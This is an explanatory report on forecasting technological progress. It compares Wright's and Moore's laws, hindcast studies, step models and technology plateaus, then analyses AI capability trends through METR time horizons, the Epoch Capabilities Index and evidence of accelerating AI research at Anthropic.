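Suppose a product's cost falls by 10% a year while cumulative production grows by 30% a year. Then w is 0.10/0.30, or one third. Production doubles every 2.3 years, and each doubling cuts the cost by 21%. Both laws fit these data perfectly, and both predict that the cost will halve in 6.9 years. Their forecasts differ only if production growth changes. If that growth slows to 10% a year, the cost still halves in 6.9 years under Moore's law, but takes 20.8 years under Wright's law.

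### Hindcasts on 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six models using cost and production data for 62 technologies, mainly in chemicals, computer hardware and energy. They included every series they could find that had at least ten years of both kinds of data without gaps. The longest series covered 39 years.

| Model | What it uses to predict cost | Result |
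|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Close behind, slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual production and earlier cumulative production | Worse at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Good fit, very poor forecasts |

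The researchers ran hindcasts from many past dates for each technology. They left the Nordhaus model out of the final comparison because its errors were large and inconsistent. The model overfit the data. Its two predictors, time and cumulative production, usually rise together, so a regression can't separate their effects. It may produce large coefficients that cancel out in the past data but not in the future.

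The other five models produced 37,745 errors. Nagy and colleagues measured each error as the absolute difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. The square root of this error grew linearly with the forecast horizon, starting between 0.16 and 0.19, depending on the model, and rising by 0.024 to 0.028 for each year of the horizon. Their summary gives this rise as "2.5% per year", which is easy to misread as the growth of the error in the cost itself. The table converts the middle of these ranges into more familiar units.

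| Years ahead | Typical error in cost | Equivalent in years if cost falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.10 | 0.9 |
| 5 | factor of 1.24 | 2.1 |
| 10 | factor of 1.55 | 4.4 |
| 20 | factor of 3.0 | 11 |

Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between the five models. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

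Wright's small lead would be hard to use in practice, because these hindcasts treated future production as known. A later test, in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, also found Wright's law only slightly better than Moore's. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off by a similar amount in the same direction.

### How Farmer and Lafond estimate the error in advance

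Farmer and Lafond wanted to estimate in advance how wrong a forecast was likely to be. Their random-walk model extends the average past trend from the latest cost, whereas Nagy and colleagues extended a fitted line that might not pass through the latest cost. Starting from the latest cost gives better forecasts on average, especially for the next few years.

The first section described the two sources of error, which are accumulated shocks and a misjudged growth rate. With the correction for not knowing the size of the shocks, the formula is

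expected squared error = s² × (N−1)/(N−3) × (τ + τ²/N)

where τ is the number of years ahead, N is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and s is the estimated standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The correction doubles the squared error when N is 5 but adds only 7% when N is 33.

In the hindcasts on 53 technologies, errors grew with the horizon much as this formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond concluded that shocks tend to carry over from one year to the next. They changed the model so that

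yearly change = trend + this year's shock + θ × last year's shock

and found that θ = 0.63 matched the errors well at all horizons up to 20 years. To check the fit, they simulated thousands of artificial datasets from the model. The real errors looked like the simulated ones when θ was 0.63, but not when it was 0.25 or zero.

This test is not fully independent, because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match the errors. Direct estimates from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25. The hindcasts are therefore better evidence of how errors grow with the forecast horizon than of how large they are overall.

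Long forecasts also come from very few technologies. A 20-year hindcast needs at least 26 years of data, and only nine of the 53 series are that long. One of the nine, the cost of milk in the United States, covers 79 years. It accounts for a third of all 8,212 forecasts and for 54 of the 121 made exactly 20 years ahead. Farmer and Lafond report that giving every technology equal weight did not change the results qualitatively, but equal weighting doesn't add the 44 technologies with too little data for a 20-year test.

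Forecast errors also fell as the trend estimate used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, so older data helped even though growth rates may drift. Forecasts more than about 11 years ahead tended to be too optimistic, although data at those horizons are limited.

Fast-improving technologies also had larger shocks. The cost of transistors fell by about 50% a year in logarithmic terms, solar modules by 10% and milk by 2%. Across the 53 technologies, the typical shock was roughly

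s = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly rate of fall

This makes the future cost of a fast-improving technology harder to predict, but not necessarily the date of a milestone. Suppose two milestones are each ten years away on trend, and each forecast uses 20 yearly changes. The formula with θ = 0.63 gives a typical error of about six years if costs fall by 5% a year, and about four years if they fall by 50% a year. The faster technology has larger shocks, but it takes less time to recover from a shock of a given size.

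### A range of dates for solar modules

Farmer and Lafond used their method to forecast the price of solar modules, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013. They had 33 yearly changes, an average fall of 10% a year and shocks of 0.15. Suppose the milestone is $0.20 per watt in 2013 dollars. The price must fall by

ln(0.82/0.20) = 1.411

in logarithmic units, so the trend reaches the milestone in 14.1 years, or 2027.

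The next step is to find the spread around the trend. When θ is included, the squared standard deviation after τ years is

s² × [(1 + 2θ(N−1)/N + θ²)(τ + τ²/N) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

With s = 0.15, N = 33 and θ = 0.63, this simplifies to

0.0422 × (τ + τ²/33) − 0.0203

For 2036, τ is 23 and the standard deviation is 1.28. The expected fall by then is 2.30, which is 0.89 (0.70 standard deviations) more than the milestone requires. A normal distribution gives a 76% chance that the price will be at or below $0.20 that year. Repeating the calculation for other years gives a range of dates.

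| Chance that the price is at or below $0.20 | Year |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2020 |
| 25% | 2022 |
| 50% | 2027 |
| 75% | 2036 |
| 90% | 2051 |

The 80% range therefore runs from 2020 to 2051, even with 33 yearly changes behind the forecast. It is wide partly because solar prices strayed far from their trend in the early 2000s, which raised the estimated size of the shocks. The range extends 24 years after the central date but only seven years before it, because a slow trend delays a milestone by more than an equally fast one brings it forward. (The price can also dip below $0.20 and rise again, so the first attainment will tend to come slightly earlier than these dates.)

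Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for about $0.10 per watt by 2024, so the price passed this milestone at least three years before the central date.

With less data, the range may have no upper end. If the same trend and shocks had been estimated from only five yearly changes, the chance of reaching the milestone would never rise to 90%, because five changes are too few to rule out a flat or upward true trend. The same formula leaves a small chance of such a trend even with 33 changes. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

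### From costs to adoption

*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this work at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. The group now also studies patent networks and diffusion, or how widely people use a technology. The review's published version cites research that uses the Second World War as a natural experiment on whether higher demand reduces costs. Governments placed wartime orders for reasons other than price, which helps researchers separate Wright's law from Moore's.

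The spread of a technology needs a different curve from its cost because use eventually levels off. Farmer and Lafond's paper included a simple extrapolation in which solar energy supplied 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 solar power supplied about 7% of the world's electricity and a smaller share of its total energy.

Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) tested S-curves on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*. They used a more flexible relative of the logistic curve, one whose inflection point need not be at half the ceiling. Their central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even when made decades ahead, with the technology at only 5% of its eventual level.

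This result is much better than the simulations in the previous section would suggest, since data from the first 5% of an S-curve provide very little information about its ceiling. The researchers found that the 120 curves had very similar shapes, so a forecaster can use older technologies to estimate what the early data don't show. But all 120 technologies had completed their growth, and someone forecasting a new technology doesn't know whether it will do the same or fail early.

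The uncertainty for an individual technology can still be large. For solar power in 2050, Wagenvoort and colleagues give a median of about 85 petawatt-hours a year and a 90% range of 18 to 290, a 16-fold difference. INET Oxford now plans to extend the programme to the diffusion and performance of artificial intelligence.

### Technologies that improve in steps

A smooth curve implies some progress every year, but many technologies stay at one level for several years and then jump. Sood, James and colleagues (2012) built a model of this pattern, called Step And Wait (SAW), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*. The model treats the length of each wait and the size of each step as separate quantities.

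The choice between a step model and an exponential changes the forecast date. Suppose a technology improves in steps of 30% every four years and has just taken one. It will reach a milestone 50% above today's level in eight years, at the second step from now, because one step isn't enough. An exponential with the same average growth, 6.6% a year, reaches it after 6.2 years. For a milestone 60% above today's level, the exponential gives 7.2 years, but the step model still gives eight.

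Sood and colleagues compared SAW with eight other models on 25 technologies in six markets: car batteries, data transfer, computer memory, printers, monitors and lighting. For each technology, they used the measure of performance that mattered most to customers. In their appendix, they divide the eight other models into three groups.

| Shape | Models |
|---|---|
| Exponential | Moore's law, Kryder's law (originally for hard disks) |
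| S-curve | Logistic, Bass, Gompertz |
| Steps | Gupta, Tobit II, SAW |

The Bass and Gompertz curves are S-curves with different formulas from the logistic. The Gompertz curve reaches its inflection point at about 37% of its ceiling, instead of at 50% as the logistic does.

In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood and colleagues held out the last five years of data and found that SAW had the smallest prediction error. They found that neither Moore's law nor Kryder's held for every technology, even within a single market. They also found that newer technologies improved faster than older ones, and that steps became smaller and waits longer when there were more competitors.

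A five-year test favours a step model, because a technology may not take any step in that time and the model can allow for this. SAW's accuracy over 20 years is less clear, because several steps will have occurred by then and their average rate matters more than the timing of the next one. Still, this is one of the broadest tests on performance rather than cost, and it does not support the idea that a single smooth curve suits most technologies.

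### The 25 studies in the review by Tsai and colleagues

Tsai and colleagues reviewed the 25 studies that met their standards, out of 5,498 search results from 1990 to 2022. Growth curves were the most popular methods. They counted 16 uses of S-curves, nine of exponentials, three of experience curves such as Wright's law, and 19 of machine learning, a category that includes ordinary linear regression.

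No method consistently gave the best forecasts. Oliveira and colleagues compared forecasts for two welding technologies and found that a flexible S-curve was best for one and a time-series model was best for the other. Yuan and colleagues found that a method designed for very short series predicted the efficiency of organic light-emitting diodes better than two S-curves did, but they had only ten data points and held out four of them for testing.

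At least six of the studies introduced or promoted a new model and found that it performed better than the older ones. This is weak evidence for the new models, because researchers can adjust their own model until it works and are less likely to publish a comparison in which it does worse. Tests by independent researchers would be more convincing.

The studies also forecast different things. Eight predicted numbers of patents or research papers, which measure activity and may rise without the technology improving. Thirteen predicted technical performance or the dates of new designs, three predicted costs, and one predicted cotton yields. Six of the 25 studies were about aircraft, so the review provides less independent evidence about whether aircraft are typical than its size suggests.

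The three cost studies cover many more technologies than most of the other studies. In one of them, Meng and colleagues compared curves with expert forecasts for six energy technologies. The curves came closer to the actual costs overall, but both approaches predicted slower progress than occurred. Farmer and Lafond's longest forecasts tended to predict faster progress than occurred, so a forecaster can't correct for bias by making every date earlier or every date later.

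### How often progress stops

AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) looked for plateaus in eleven series. It found 23 periods of progress, lasting 5 to 78 years and averaging 20, and 18 plateaus, lasting 5 to 53 years and averaging 21.

| Performance measure | Start of each plateau and its length |
|---|---|
| Fuel efficiency of farm tractors | 1940 (30 years) |
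| Pulling force of locomotives | 1955 (10) |
| Efficiency of steam power plants | 1933 (5), 1943 (5), 1960 (10) |
| Altitude reached by people | 1935 (16), 1970 (53) |
| Land speed record | 1909 (12), 1939 (24), 1970 (27) |
| Height of tallest structure | 1963 (46) |
| Highest superconducting temperature | 1988 (27) |
| Particle accelerator energy | 1935 (5), 1960 (20) |
| Intensity of artificial light | 1943 (17), 1976 (19) |
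| Capacity of fibre-optic cables over distance | 1985 (5) |
| Longest bridge span | 1937 (45) |

The survey does not include the official airspeed record, which has stood since 1976. Its 50-year plateau would be the second longest in the table. Aircraft speed has therefore plateaued for unusually long, though plateaus themselves are not unusual.

Rapid growth can stop with little warning. Lasers raised the record for light intensity ten-billion-fold in 16 years, but it then didn't rise for 19 years. Any curve fitted to the years of rapid growth would have predicted the next milestones far too early.

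If progress had a one-in-20 chance of stopping each year, roughly what an average run of 20 years implies, a trend under way today would have a 60% chance of lasting another ten years and a 36% chance of lasting another twenty. These figures are only illustrative, because AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye and the technologies are not a random sample. It took the series from Sahal's 1981 book on innovation and its own research on discontinuities.

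The counts also have problems that could bias the results in different directions. The 18 plateaus include two periods for particle accelerators in which progress slowed but did not stop. Some others, such as the one in tractor efficiency, lasted until the data ended, so their full length is unknown and the average plateau length may be too low.

AI Impacts suggests several possible causes for the plateaus. A design may reach its physical limits or become too large to use. Cheap fuel can remove the reason to make tractors more efficient, regulation can hinder progress, and a war can divert researchers to other work. Several of the plateaus cover the Second World War. Progress can restart when engineers adopt a new basic design, so a plateau doesn't show that a technology has stopped improving for good.

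### Why costs may be easier to forecast than performance

Farmer and Lafond chose unit costs because they had the data and could use it to compare very different technologies. Most of the large tests also use unit costs, and they share much of the same data. Nagy and colleagues took their figures from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, which also supplied most of Farmer and Lafond's. The agreement between the two studies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate datasets.

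Costs have some advantages over performance records for a forecaster. Buyers nearly always want a lower price, while demand for more speed can disappear, as it did for airliners. Manufacturers can also cut costs in many ways, such as using cheaper materials, building larger factories and reducing waste, so one obstacle is less likely to stop progress. Firms also report costs every year, whereas a record changes only when someone tries to break it.

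Some costs have a floor. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity, and the price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. Even if everything else became free, the electricity would be only 60% cheaper unless power plants used less coal. Nuclear electricity in the United States became 13% more expensive each year in the series that Farmer and Lafond collected. They excluded that series from their hindcasts because the technology wasn't improving.

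Unit costs can also hide changes in the product. Farmer and Lafond point out that televisions improved greatly over the period they studied, so the price of one television understates the progress. A modern transistor likewise differs from an early one. Making power plants cleaner and safer raises their cost, which looks like a decline in the technology if cost is the only measure.

Wright's original law described the cost of building aircraft, not their speed. A manufacturer can keep learning to build the same airliner more cheaply for decades, so a good forecast of its cost is little help in predicting when a faster one will appear.

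## Which curve best describes AI capability data so far?

An exponential curve fits the best-known measure of AI progress well from 2019 to early 2025, but progress since then has been faster than that curve implied. In a test on data from 2023 onwards, two exponentials, one for older models and a steeper one for newer models, predicted later results better than a single exponential.

The measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task.

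### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out a particular type of file from a list of four, takes a person three seconds. Writing a program to convert data between two formats, working out the rules only from examples, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes eight hours.

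Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no such times.

Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50%. This is a logistic curve, but it relates success to the logarithm of task length, so its shape isn't evidence for or against progress leveling off over time.

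For example, Kwa and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's o3 model has a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. They also found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the factor for o3 is five, β is 0.86, its 80% horizon is 22 minutes, and its chance of completing an eight-hour task is 22%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

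### Why METR chose an exponential

In the last step, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons for 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025. The horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, and 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. A straight line between these two points gives 73 minutes for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. An exponential gives 7 minutes, which is closer to the 5.4 minutes METR measured on its original tasks.

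METR also tried a hyperbola, but the exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better. It rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and because small differences in the data could produce very different ceilings. The second problem arises because, as described earlier, the early part of a logistic is almost an exponential. This is a good reason to distrust any fitted ceiling, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling, and critics have fitted logistics to METR's data despite this problem.

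A high R² would not be enough to show which curve best describes the data. At this rate of growth, six years of data would give an R² of about 0.97 even if the models were typically above or below the trend by a factor of 1.5.

The 2025 data already showed some sign of faster growth. o3's horizon was significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), and the models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. The rate also depended on the tasks, with the horizon doubling about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a separate benchmark of real software problems.

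### Time horizons by late 2026

In January 2026 METR expanded its tasks from 170 to 228 and re-measured 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the original tasks. Since 2024, it had doubled every 89 days. Of the re-measured models whose old and new scores METR compares, six set a record on release. An exponential fitted to those six doubles every 137 days and has an R² of 0.96.

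On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added much longer tasks. Citing the news outlet The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

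| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
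| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week | |

The rows from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 use the January 2026 tasks, so they differ from the figures above. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR.

Extending the seven-month doubling trend from o3's original 110 minutes gives a horizon of about 13 hours for November 2026. The actual horizon was one work week, which is about three times as long if a work week is 40 hours.

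The latest doubling time is harder to estimate than the long-run one. The rise from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to 40 hours was 2.9 doublings within a year, so each took about four months at most. The rise from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 40 was only 1.7 doublings in nine and a half months, or one every five and a half months. Both estimates are rough, because METR changed the tasks in between and measured Opus 4.6 very poorly.

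### Too few long tasks

Unlike a test score, a time horizon has no upper limit, but METR needs hard enough tasks to measure it. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the point where its success rate would fall to 50% lies beyond the data. The upper end of the confidence interval then rises steeply. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at the latest rate.

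METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR had human completion times for only five of the set's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

Errors in task length affect the doubling time less than the horizon itself. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles, but the slope of the trend on a logarithmic scale doesn't change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by including failed human attempts and the uncertainty in completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a plausible systematic error changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3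 in either direction. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that factor shifts the date of a milestone by about four months.

This result depends on the errors being similar for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true horizon would have grown faster than the measured one.

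Changing the set of tasks can alter the slope too. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of public evidence available up to August 2026, Costa (2026) compared seven models that METR had measured on both the old and new sets of tasks. One doubling on the old set corresponded to 1.206 doublings on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39), which would shorten the old doubling time of 165 days to 137 days. The change of tasks therefore seems to account for most of the drop to 131 days, although METR fitted its two trends to slightly different sets of models.

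Some doublings of the time horizon also require more improvement than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AI models to measure how a task's difficulty for a model varies with the time a person needs to complete it. Difficulty hardly changes across tasks that take a person between two and 30 minutes. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from three minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder.

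This may explain some of the rapid growth in 2024, because the frontier crossed that range between late 2023 and early 2025. It can't explain the later growth, which was all above 30 minutes. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November, doubling every 113 days.

### Why benchmark scores look logistic

Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. Scores can't exceed 100%, so they must eventually level off even if models' underlying ability keeps growing.

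Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use this formula for a model's score on a benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C−D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The slope α is high if the questions are all about equally hard and low if their difficulty varies widely. If C grows by a constant amount each year, the score follows a logistic curve over time, with a ceiling of 100%.

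Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability grows by 0.55 units a year. On a hypothetical benchmark with α = 5, the score at half-year intervals would be 6%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 94%. If capability started growing twice as fast when the score reached 50%, the score would be 94% half a year later and 99.6% a year later. Progress on the benchmark would then seem to have almost stopped, even though capability was growing at double its old rate.

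A logistic is still a sensible curve for dating a milestone such as 90% on one benchmark. Its ceiling comes from the scoring system and doesn't have to be estimated from early data. (Errors in the questions can put the real ceiling somewhat below 100%.)

### Joining benchmarks into one index

Models reach the top scores on each benchmark quickly, often within months, so no single benchmark can show a long trend. Ho and colleagues therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Many models had scores on several of the same benchmarks, which let the researchers estimate every C, D and α at once. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

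Frontier capability on this scale rose in roughly a straight line, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year. The scale has no natural unit, so Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's horizons:

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The R² was 0.85. A straight line on the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, which gives the two measures some support from each other. Growth of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, a doubling time of 4.1 months. (Ho and colleagues give about five months in their main text and about four in a footnote.)

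The shape of the trend still depends on the formula used to convert test scores. Scores can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. The distances between models come from the assumption that scores follow an S-curve. Costa illustrates the effect of such choices using six models that had taken both MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A one-unit gain on MMLU matched a gain on MMLU-Pro of about one unit with two common S-shaped conversions, 1.3 units with raw percentages, and nearly two units with logarithms of the scores.

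The index also reduces each model to a single number, although companies aim for different strengths. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, and Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Estimates for the newest benchmarks are even less certain. Few models have done well on them yet, so Ho and colleagues think the index probably overstates how hard these benchmarks are.

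### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, asks which curve best predicts results that it was not fitted to. It uses four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools

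The table lists the eight curves and what each would mean for the time horizon. Because Epoch AI uses the logarithm of the horizon, a straight line in its study is an exponential in METR's.

| Curve | Formula | Meaning for the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant doubling time |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Two doubling times, with a possible jump |
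| Line with a possible break | One line, or two with a break chosen from the data | Doubling time may change once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Doubling time shrinks slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Growth rate rises by a constant amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t+t0)^p, with p above 1 | Growth rate rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Double exponential, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially |
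| Hyperbola | a + b/(t0−t) | Infinite at date t0 |

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. The first one that OpenAI released, o1-preview, appeared in September 2024.

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted the curves to results from the earliest few models, predicted the results of all later models, then added one more result to the fit and repeated the process. For the time horizon, the first fit used data up to January 2024. The main score was the error on models released within six months of the last data used. Epoch AI chose that period in advance as a compromise between testing real forecasts and having enough data.

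It also prepared the data in four ways, and the main conclusions were the same each time. One used only models that set a record, and another used the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two tracked the best available performance day by day, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three, fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models were a step ahead of the others, and their trend was two to three times as steep. Several steadily steepening curves also did well on individual measures. Epoch AI tested the rankings by dropping individual results or blocks of data and checking whether a different curve ranked first. It couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

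On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained their models for such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

The study is good evidence that a single exponential no longer fits, but weaker evidence for any particular replacement. A separate trend for reasoning models describes past data well, but nobody could have fitted one in early 2024, before any had come out, and it doesn't help predict the next change. Starting a new speed trend for aircraft with the first jet has the same limitation. Six months is also too short to show whether growth will keep accelerating, because a quadratic and a hyperbola can be almost identical over that period.

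None of the eight curves has a ceiling, and only the two that allow separate lines can represent a slowdown. Epoch AI was testing for acceleration, so the results provide little evidence about whether progress will eventually level off.

### METR's assessment of progress at Anthropic

METR looked for a more recent acceleration at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. METR staff spent eleven weeks there, from August to October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they conclude that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

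The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

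This acceleration comes on top of the one Epoch AI found, because METR's comparison period already includes the first year of reasoning models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

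The estimate depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He writes that with only the public models, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

METR's data count against a jump alone, but a jump combined with faster growth is possible. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong user replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast also fitted quite well. A jump and faster growth look similar over the past year but lead to different forecasts for later milestones, because a single jump doesn't raise the growth rate.

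The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it, but the range of 1.1 to 2.9 includes values well below the threshold. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on expected rather than observed progress.

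METR also had evidence that outsiders can't check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

### Few sources and mostly well-defined tasks

The public evidence comes from a small number of organisations. In Costa's audit, 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from METR's measurements on its expanded set of tasks. These results share tasks and methods, so they can all be wrong in the same way. Costa's sample is not a complete record of AI models, but the evidence outside it probably also comes from few sources, because few groups run long series of comparable tests. Epoch AI's four measures overlap too, since its general and mathematics indexes both use FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

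Missing data also make it hard to fit curves against anything other than time. Only seven of the 62 models Costa examined had both a METR horizon and a public estimate of the computing power used in training. None of the 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had a METR horizon.

The three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's study concentrate on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these subjects, which makes the subjects easier to use in training. Progress elsewhere may have been slower. METR's November update included some tasks that need more judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, AI models designed new tests for METR, whose researchers found none of the tests useful. In the other, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical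 arguments.

Epoch AI's staff found a similar gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the organisation. None of the models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, met the standard expected of an employee.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from the index with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from whose completion times are measured. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix problems in METR's software. A task that METR counts as ten hours long could therefore take an experienced employee an hour or two.

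A constant gap would delay milestones in real work without changing the growth rate. A 33-fold gap would delay them by five doublings, or about 18 months at the latest rate. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. If that continues, the curve for real work will rise more slowly as well as start later, though four months of data from one company are not enough to establish a trend.

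## What became of forecasts that AI progress would soon level off?

Several researchers have fitted S-curves to AI data and concluded that progress would soon slow. The most specific of these forecasts failed eleven days after the date on the paper, when METR published a time horizon several times higher than the curve allowed. Another forecast counts AI systems and papers instead of measuring what AI can do, and because it runs to 2040, it is too early to score most of it.

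### A logistic fitted to METR's time horizons

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve to METR's measurements of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). METR had said that a logistic fit put the inflection point far in the future. The new fit put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

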